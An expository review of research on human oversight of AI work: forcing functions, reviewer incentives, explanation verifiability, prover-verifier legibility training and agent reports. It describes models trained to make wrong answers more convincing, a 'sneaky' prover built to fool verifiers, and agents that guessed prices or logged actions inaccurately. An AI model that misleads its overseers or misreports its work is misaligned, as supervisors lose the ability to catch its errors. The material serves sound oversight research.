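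If so, an interface has to interrupt the habit. *Cognitive forcing functions* are features that make people think before they see or accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three. In the first, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The study compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of the two also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure.

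The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, this is how often people chose the ingredient to remove correctly, and how often they followed the AI's mistake:

| Design | Chose correctly | Followed the AI's mistake |
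|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | – |

Forcing therefore undid a little under half of the harm that bad advice caused. It did not improve results overall, as people identified the right ingredient on 57% of all questions with forcing and 56% without it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing reduced overreliance, but people also made less use of good advice.

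Participants found the forcing designs more complex and tended to trust and like them less, though the differences in trust and liking could be due to chance. Across all the AI-assisted designs, those who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

The benefits also depended on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured *need for cognition*, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A fully correct answer required removing the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove, so their gains differed only on the harder, two-part answer.

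*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly concludes from later work that forcing functions and related measures reduce overreliance without making people better at telling when to rely on AI. The form of the interruption also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Combining the two showed no advantage. Both experiments suggest that designers who choose a review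 screen by user ratings could pick the wrong one.

The effects of forcing functions could reflect either people weighing time and effort or people following habits. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing functions as adding to the time and effort of accepting the AI's answer. A 30-second wait, for instance, removes much of the time saved by accepting it immediately. The effect of the $0.50 bonus is harder to explain by fixed habit. But if people are weighing time and effort, it is harder to explain why explanations they barely examine affect them.

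People may also weigh the effort of checking only when they form a habit, and not reconsider it afterwards. Someone who learns over fifty harmless prompts that reading them is a waste of time could keep approving without reading even after the interface makes reading easier, because they no longer look long enough to notice the change. If so, the second premise holds better over weeks than from one prompt to the next, and the interface may have to interrupt people to introduce a quicker check.

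### Paying people to watch for rare errors

Organisations can try to counter both effort and habit by paying for good results. This becomes harder as AI systems improve, even apart from the attention people lose when errors are rare. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the problem the *human-AI contracting paradox*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) presents a general version of their model.

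An employer gives a worker AI outputs to review. The employer can't see how hard the worker looks, only whether the final result is right, and so pays a reward *R* for each correct result. If the worker accepts everything, results are correct with probability 1 − *p*. If the worker checks, this rises to 1 − *p* + *p* × *d*. Checking therefore increases the worker's expected pay by *R* × *p* × *d*, and a worker who cares only about money and effort will check only if that is at least the cost of the effort:

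*R* ≥ *c* / (*p* × *d*)

Halving the error rate doubles the reward needed. The employer must also pay it for nearly every item, including the many that the AI got right without help. Suppose a check costs the worker $1 of effort and exposes an error 9 times in 10, and each missed error costs the employer $10,000:

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Average loss one check prevents | Reward needed per correct result |
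|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900 | $11 |
| 2% | $180 | $56 |
| 0.1% | $9 | $1,111 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a check prevents a loss nine times the value of the effort it takes, but the employer would have to pay over a thousand dollars per item to get it done. With these numbers, rewarding accuracy is worthwhile only above an error rate of about 1.1%, while checking itself is worthwhile down to about 0.01%. Between those rates, a rational employer would not reward accuracy, and errors well worth finding would go unchecked.

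Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed grows without limit as errors become rarer, even under more elaborate schemes such as spot checks or paying workers for agreeing with one another. The minimum they prove for the general case grows more slowly than 1/*p*, however. Their model also assumes that pay can't be negative. An employer who could fine the worker $1,111 for each missed error would create the same incentive at little cost, but few people would take a job on those terms.

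*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, explains that an organisation facing this problem may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It recommends AI whose strengths and weaknesses are predictable, so that people can concentrate on the tasks it does badly.

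Yin and colleagues propose paying workers to catch *seeded errors*, known mistakes planted among the real items. If 5% of items contain a seeded error and a worker earns $22 for correcting each one, the worker earns about $1 on average per item checked, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own. Workers must be unable to recognise the planted items without checking them, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people have already corrected. Their experiments used existing survey and protein data with a formula for worker effort, so they did not test how real people would respond.

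People respond to bonuses, sometimes in unhelpful ways. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify distorted photographs while seeing an AI's suggestions and its confidence in them. A baseline group earned the same amount for every correct answer. Two other groups earned less per correct answer but got a bonus for each one they chose to work out themselves. One group could earn the bonus on every photograph, the other only on those where the AI's confidence was low.

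Offering the bonus everywhere cut the share of suggestions that people accepted outright from 51% to 13%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Participants often chose to solve an item and then submitted the AI's answer anyway, which would earn nothing on a seeded error. The targeted bonus raised accuracy to 65.3% overall, and from 50% to 57% on photographs where people tend to do better than the AI. It also slowed people down, so they completed about 24 photographs instead of 25. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group, so under a fixed effort budget the targeted bonus slightly reduced the amount of correct work.

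Better AI can also reduce checking because people misjudge it. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse AI stayed more alert. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, show mathematically that people who overrate an AI can cut their effort so much that improving the AI makes the joint results worse over some range. Telling people the true error rate would help here, but it wouldn't help in the contracting model, where the worker already knows the error rate and still has no reason to check.

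### When someone else bears the loss

The rule *p* × *L* × *d* > *c* counts the whole loss, but supervisors often bear only part of it. If a supervisor bears a share *s*, the check is worth their own time only when *p* × *s* × *L* × *d* > *c*. In the example with a 10% error rate, a 3-minute check prevents an average loss of 5.4 minutes. A supervisor who bears a tenth of the loss saves only 0.54 minutes, so they have no selfish reason to check. They would have to bear at least 56% of the loss for the check to be worth their time.

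A rater who judges answers for training bears almost none of the loss if a model learns from a mistaken approval. A user who approves an agent's commands may bear all of the loss if a command wipes their own files, or hardly any if it leaks a customer's data. Suppose 5 commands in 1,000 are dangerous, and reading one takes 15 seconds and reveals the danger 9 times in 10. Reading every command is worth the time if a dangerous one would do damage equivalent to about an hour of the user's time. If the user bears only a tenth of the damage, it would have to be equivalent to over nine hours before reading was worthwhile for them. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment had no code of their own at risk, so they could have approved commands because checking wasn't worth their time, just as plausibly as out of habit.

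Liability law can change how much of the cost of harm a supervisor bears. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, model how to divide liability between a manufacturer, who decides how many situations the AI can handle without help, and a human operator, who must sometimes intervene. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* considers users whose reliance on an AI prediction may harm others, and who may overestimate its accuracy. Making users pay for harm gives them a reason to check, but it can weaken the manufacturer's reason to prevent errors. Liability also does little to encourage checking when users wrongly believe that the AI hardly ever fails, because they see little risk of having to pay.

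Interface designers rarely control pay or liability, but they can reduce the time a check takes. In the report example, the supervisor who bears a tenth of the loss would have a reason to check each claim if each check took less than about 32 seconds and was still as likely to expose an error.

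## Explanations that persuade and explanations that expose errors

Cutting a check from 3 minutes to 32 seconds helps only if the shorter check still exposes errors. The third premise in the case for effort-saving interfaces is that presentation can make checking easier without hiding mistakes. Designers often try to do this by having the AI explain its answer, since reading an explanation usually takes less time than solving the problem. But AI systems also explain their wrong answers, often just as fluently.

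### What a passed check is worth

A check is *diagnostic* when its result is likely to differ between correct and incorrect work. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, gives the amount that a supervisor learns from it. Let *p* be the base rate of errors, *w* the share of wrong answers that pass the check and *r* the share of right answers that pass. The chance that an answer is wrong, once it has passed, is:

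*P*(wrong | passed) = (*p* × *w*) / (*p* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and a check passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 855 right ones and 30 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes has a 3.4% chance of being wrong. If the check instead passed 90% of wrong answers, 90 of them would get through alongside the same 855 right ones, and the chance of error would be 9.5%, close to the 10% before checking. Failing the check would also be weaker evidence of an error, since only 18% of the answers that failed would be wrong, compared with 61% in the first case.

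The value of a pass depends on the ratio *w* / *r*, which is about 0.32 for the first check and 0.95 for the second. If the ratio is 1, a pass leaves the chance of error at 10%, however long the check took. The earlier examples used *d* for the chance that a check exposes an error, which is 1 − *w*, and assumed that right answers always pass.

Judging an answer by whether its explanation is convincing is a check of this kind. If explanations of wrong answers convince people as often as explanations of right ones, a reader who is convinced has no evidence that the answer is right, even if the explanation is short.

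*Explanations are a Means to an End*, a 2025 paper, similarly values an explanation by how much it improves decisions. It treats an explanation as computed from the AI's input and prediction, so an ideal reader who already had both, and unlimited time to think, would gain nothing from it. Real readers benefit only if the explanation saves them effort or gives them facts they didn't have.

### Explanations that raise acceptance

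By 2020, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if they had stopped checking its recommendations.

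Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online and kept about 100 per condition after screening. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

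On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. On both beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to improve decisions when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. For the reviews, explanations that a team member prepared by hand did not significantly improve on the automatic ones. The team also tried giving the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often but were no more accurate overall, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer didn't help them identify the right one.

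Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, highlighting the reasons for its answer improved people's accuracy by about 5% compared with showing its confidence alone. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and they learned after each one whether they had been right. They may have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and stopped trusting it.

The same pattern appears with explanations written by language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who saw a wrong answer without an explanation or sources still answered correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.2% when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

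In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also measured time. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, and deliberately made about 30% of the facts wrong. One group could open the article, while another saw an explanation written by a language model. They told this group that a different AI would check each answer, but they had prompted the model to justify it.

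People took 25 seconds on average to reach a correct judgement with the explanation and 46 seconds with the article. But people with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, compared with 71.5% for those with the article. These acceptance rates and the groups' overall accuracy (81% and 86%) imply that people caught about 4 in 10 errors with the explanation and 7 in 10 with the article. Both groups therefore caught errors at about the same rate per minute. A third group, who saw relevant passages from the article, caught more errors per minute than either.

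### Explanations that people can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this, then checked whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five results with verifiable explanations, including the maze studies described earlier. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and confidence. This fits the theory closely, but it isn't an independent test, because Fok and Weld sorted studies whose results were already public.

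The mazes are an example, since checking a highlighted path takes far less work than finding a way out. Even a poor AI is useful when its answers are this easy to check. Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 10% of the time, and can always tell when the AI is right. By accepting those answers and working out the rest alone, the person is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

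Even in a maze, a path may let the supervisor verify only part of what they need to know. A path that crosses a wall doesn't show that there is no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one doesn't answer it. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Many researchers have tried to make explanations *faithful*, meaning that they accurately describe how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than whether the explanation lets people verify the answer, though faithful explanations can help people learn what an AI is good at. A list of a large model's weights is faithful, but nobody can use it to check an answer. A sentence from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm lets people check an answer about his birthplace, even if the AI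 reached that answer some other way.

Their argument can be broken down into four premises:

1. An explanation improves decisions only if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.
2. It helps them do so only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong.
3. It reliably looks different only if the reader can test it against something other than the AI's word.
4. Most explanations give the reader too little to test.

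If all four are true, most explanations don't improve decisions. The second follows from Bayes' rule. The third is easier to dispute, because an explanation can reveal a flaw in the AI even when the reader can't verify its answer. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis without knowing whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld accept that such cases occur but expect them to be rare, since an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Sometimes the answer is right even though the reason is bad. A reader who notices the bad reason may then wrongly reject the answer, and will at best have to solve the problem from scratch.

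Two-sided arguments are another possible counterexample. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge AI answers to university entrance problems in maths, physics and chemistry, most of which they could not solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. Each format had 25 participants, who earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The last column of this table applies Bayes' rule to their results to show how often an accepted answer would be wrong if only 10% of all answers were wrong:

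| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted answers that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 9.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 8.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 7.1% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 7.9% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 7.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones better than the answer alone did, although they conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped. The summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Measured by *d′*, people who saw the full reasoning did slightly better (0.57) than those who saw both sides (0.54), and those who saw only the answer did worst (0.16). Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so many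 of the differences could be due to chance.

Even at face value, the gains are small. An answer accepted after reading both sides would have a 7.1% chance of being wrong, down from 10%, compared with 3.4% for an answer that passes the first check in the Bayes example. The third premise is therefore more plausible with "usually" in place of "only", because people can get some help from explanations they can't verify, but probably not much.

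### A measure of error verifiability

*Error verifiability* is how well the reasons that accompany an answer let a reader tell whether the answer is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes a measure of it called *v*<sub>bal</sub>, short for balanced verifiability. Raters judge each answer with and without the reasons. The answers then fall into four cells, depending on whether they are right and whether the judgement without reasons was correct:

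| Answer | Judgement without reasons | Score | What good reasons should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | *v*<sub>FP</sub> | Expose the error |
| Wrong | Reject | *v*<sub>TN</sub> | Avoid making the error convincing |
| Right | Reject | *v*<sub>FN</sub> | Show that the answer is right |
| Right | Accept | *v*<sub>TP</sub> | Avoid raising unfounded doubt |

Each score is the share of answers in that cell that raters judge correctly once they see the reasons. The measure is the average of the four:

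*v*<sub>bal</sub> = (*v*<sub>FP</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TP</sub>) / 4

A rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time is also right 90% of the time. But that rater scores 1 in both cells with right answers and 0 in both cells with wrong answers, so *v*<sub>bal</sub> is 0.5, the same as for guessing. A rater who rejects everything also scores 0.5, as does one who ignores the reasons and repeats every earlier judgement, because they score 1 where that judgement was correct and 0 where it was not.

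A score above 0.5 does not prove that the reasons helped, because a rater who solves the problem again may correct an earlier mistake without using the reasons. Comparing different reasons for the same answers gives better evidence, since the answers are then equally hard to judge.

### What improves verifiability

The study applied the measure to maths problems and factual questions, with three language models as raters. It followed two small models through *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Their accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points on a set of school maths problems, but *v*<sub>bal</sub> changed little. In one of the models, training towards preferred answers made errors harder to catch. Raters who saw the reasons caught 72% of the wrong answers in the first cell before this training and 60% after it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found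 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

Larger models didn't do better either. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest *v*<sub>bal</sub>, mainly because raters missed more of these models' errors. Stronger models don't necessarily give worse reasons. They get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes come from harder questions and may be more subtle.

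The team then tried rewriting the reasons from three small models while leaving the answers unchanged. Some rewrites changed only the style, by simplifying the language, numbering the steps or making the wording more formal. Two other methods added information. The first compared the answer with several other answers to the same question and pointed out disagreements. The second had a stronger model check each factual claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text. The changes in *v*<sub>bal</sub> were:

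| Rewriting method | Maths | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Change of style only | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Comparison with other answers | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Fact-checking by a stronger model | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Comparing answers helped on every maths test but was unreliable for facts. Contradictory calculations can reveal a mistake, but a disagreement about a fact doesn't show which version is right. Fact-checking helped all three models, but a developer whose checker can find the errors could often use it to correct the answers instead, which is the same limitation the blue path had in the maze study.

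Making uncertain answers sound uncertain barely helped. The team ranked answers by three measures of the model's confidence and rewrote varying shares of the least confident ones. Rewriting none or all of them usually worked best, and the gain was typically below 0.02. The models' confidence did not predict well enough which answers were wrong.

Nearly all of these results come from language models acting as raters. The only human test involved 19 undergraduates, who each judged eight maths answers without reasons and eight with them. They were right 83.6% of the time without reasons and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. The language models improved with reasons, from 55.0% to 84.8% when they could not think before answering. They agreed moderately with the students, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students were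 already good at the problems, so the study provides little evidence about supervisors checking work beyond their ability.

Explanations can also sway language models. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. When a plausible explanation accompanied the answer, they rejected only 29.7% and 12.6%. Their average *d′* didn't clearly change, so they had mostly become more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, much as people did in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could miss the problem. But two of the 14 models rejected more wrong answers with explanations, so a verifiability score may depend on which models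 do the rating.

### Training for legibility

Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call such reasoning *legible*. They first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding only right answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

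As a remedy, they tested a game between two models. A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger *prover* switches between a helpful role and a "sneaky" one. It is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as correct, but they must actually be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. In each new round, a fresh verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones, so the same tricks are less likely to work again.

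The game is designed to have two properties. *Completeness* means that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects wrong solutions, even those written to fool it. In terms of Bayes' rule, *r* should be close to 1 and *w* close to 0, even when an opponent tries to raise *w*.

Over the rounds of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, although the training used only the small verifier's judgments and none from people. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as legible as the untrained prover's and more often correct. Contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, though this result comes from a pilot with design flaws. The training may therefore produce a model that is better at deceiving people when told to.

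The size of the verifier mattered too. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

Training for legibility lowered accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the original figures as about 60% accuracy with the game and 80% when training only for right answers. They tried to avoid this loss by training a *solver* only to find right answers and a *translator* to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer.

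On 1,024 maths problems, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained much like Kirchner's prover. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may partly explain its lower score. The experiment shows that this kind of training can preserve accuracy, but not that it helps supervisors find errors, because Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily.

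Ordinary training also seems to make reasoning somewhat less legible. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. They gave weaker models progressively longer openings of each piece and measured how often those models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the weaker ones, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, while another in the top four for accuracy ranked first.

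Roytburg and colleagues used only reasoning that led to right answers, so they mainly measured whether it helps a reader continue rather than whether it exposes a mistake. Their measure partly predicted how well weak models could verify maths and logic, but it doesn't account for human effort. Three of the models with the most useful reasoning averaged about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens per problem, or roughly 3,000 words or more, which is far too much to read in 45 seconds.

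A better layout can make reasoning easier to check without retraining the model. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared ordinary step-by-step text with three interactive formats. People verified the reasoning correctly 73.5% of the time with the text and 80.6% to 85.6% of the time with the interactive formats, of which a graph worked best. They were also better at finding the wrong step when they used the interactive formats.

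The finding that changes of style did little for *v*<sub>bal</sub> may not apply to people, because the raters in that study were language models, which process the whole text however it is laid out. People skim and lose their place, so a layout that helps them follow each step can expose errors they would otherwise miss, even if it adds no new information.

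## How an agent should report finished work

An agent may open thirty web pages or change thirty files to finish a task, whereas a written solution to a maths problem may run to a dozen lines. The person who set the task is often doing something else while the agent works, and when they come back, they know only what the interface shows them about how the agent got there.

Designers have four main ways to present finished work. They can show the full *trace* (the record of the agent's steps) or summarise the process in a diagram or a short text. They can list the requirements the result meets and the assumptions the agent made. In programming, they often present the result with the tests it has passed.

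### A guessed ticket price

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser for its user. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family with two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

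Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. An error like this is easy to miss because the rest of the work can be correct. If the agent guessed $5 too high for a child's ticket and did the arithmetic correctly, the passes would appear to save $20 more than they did.

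The agent also had to make choices that the question left open. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Only two participants noticed the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.

Magentic-UI showed these participants a full trace with text and screenshots, which contained most of the information, but they found it long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed unlikely, so a reasonable guess at a ticket price gave them little reason to check. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Reading the trace did not always help. In a pizza-ordering task, the log recorded three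 items added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

This is how the guessed price might appear in each of the four formats:

| Format | What the supervisor might see |
|---|---|
| Full trace | One line among many steps and screenshots |
| Summary of the process | An ordinary step, such as "look up ticket prices" |
| Requirements and assumptions | A separate entry, such as "youth price not found, estimated" |
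| Result with passing tests | Nothing, if the tests cover only the arithmetic |

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin's team made three shorter presentations by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A text with citations explained the answer, and clicking an underlined phrase opened the relevant screenshot. The third listed requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions. The full trace remained available beside all three.

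Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished tasks were correct. They could also answer that they didn't have enough information, which the team counted as right for some tasks. Each design came with two wrong results and one right one:

| Design | Accuracy on wrong results | Accuracy on right results | Average time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
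| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong results correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each design had its own tasks, so the errors in the list tasks may have been easier to catch. People also took about a third longer with the lists, so they caught errors at about the same rate per minute as people using citations. People using the flowchart caught the fewest errors, both in total and per minute.

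Participants' reasons help explain this. When they accepted a wrong result, they most often said that the process seemed reasonable. An agent that guesses a youth price still follows a reasonable process of opening a website, looking up prices, multiplying and subtracting. A summary at that level of detail looks much the same whether or not one of the steps went wrong, so approving of it doesn't show that the result is correct.

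Because the lists left out the process, some participants found them disconnected from what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. They did like seeing which choices the agent had made and what it had been unable to find. Participants ranked the full trace last for overall preference, but those asked which format would best help them check results ranked it first.

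The third study therefore combined the list with the trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant step and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged eight results, half of which were wrong, using this interface for four and the ordinary Magentic-UI trace for the other four.

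Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong result with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% and 73%, respectively, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the new interface's advantage was two fewer correct results wrongly rejected.

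The new interface also made people more confident when they were wrong. On a seven-point scale, average confidence in the wrong results that people accepted rose from 3.6 with the ordinary trace to 4.8 with the new interface. With the ordinary trace, people were much more confident in the right results they accepted, averaging 5.0, so a low rating was a useful sign that a result needed a second look. With the new interface, confidence in right results averaged 4.7, about the same as for wrong ones, so a low rating was no longer a useful sign.

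The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the interval for the rise in mistaken confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden an advantage the new interface would have for people with less time.

The green ticks are a likely cause of the extra confidence, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge. The team ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if the trace was wrong. An agent that fills in its own checklist would do the same, so a family could see a green tick beside "find the youth price" when the agent had misread the page. An entry that marks a guess is more useful because it gives the supervisor something specific to look up. The studies didn't test the two halves of the list separately, but their results support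 showing assumptions and missing information more than showing ticks.

In a good report on the aquarium, the agent might note beside the saving that the youth price was an estimate, and that each dollar of error in that price changes the saving by $4. The supervisor would then know which number to check and how much it matters. Nobody has tested a report like this, and it would work only if the agent kept track of what it had guessed. The agent would also have to be selective, because it makes far more assumptions than anyone wants to read, and participants in the third study already found the amount of material overwhelming. The assumptions that could change the answer most should come first.

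### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can run automated tests on finished work instead of relying on the agent's own assessment, but tests catch only the errors they trigger. A *silent defect* is an error that leaves the visible signs of success intact, such as a bug in code that passes all its tests.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. For each person, the agent produced correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed the supplied tests in two. Participants had to get a passing result before submitting their work. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

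In one task, the code had to add up each member's approved charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's version ignored refunds, and the tests passed anyway. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the problem, because the total should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix (79%), they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Success varied widely between tasks, from 9 of 12 people fixing the refund problem to 1 of 12 fixing code that wrongly merged classes when one began exactly as another ended. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

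Hardly anyone simply accepted the passing tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 cases:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. The most common failure came early. In 23 cases, people did only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. Such checks take effort and feel careful, but if the example contains no refunds, code that ignores refunds will give the right answer every time. In five cases, people tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the one they had. In another five,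 they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

The difference between the two halves of the experiment supports this account. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the second half, they did extra checks about as often as before (91% of cases, compared with 92%), but they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. More of their checks related to the requirements, and they interpreted the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

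Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so this doesn't show that making people wait would help them find more. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed a defect, compared with 43% when they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring supervisors' attention by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore easily make the best ones look idle.

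Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no clear effect.

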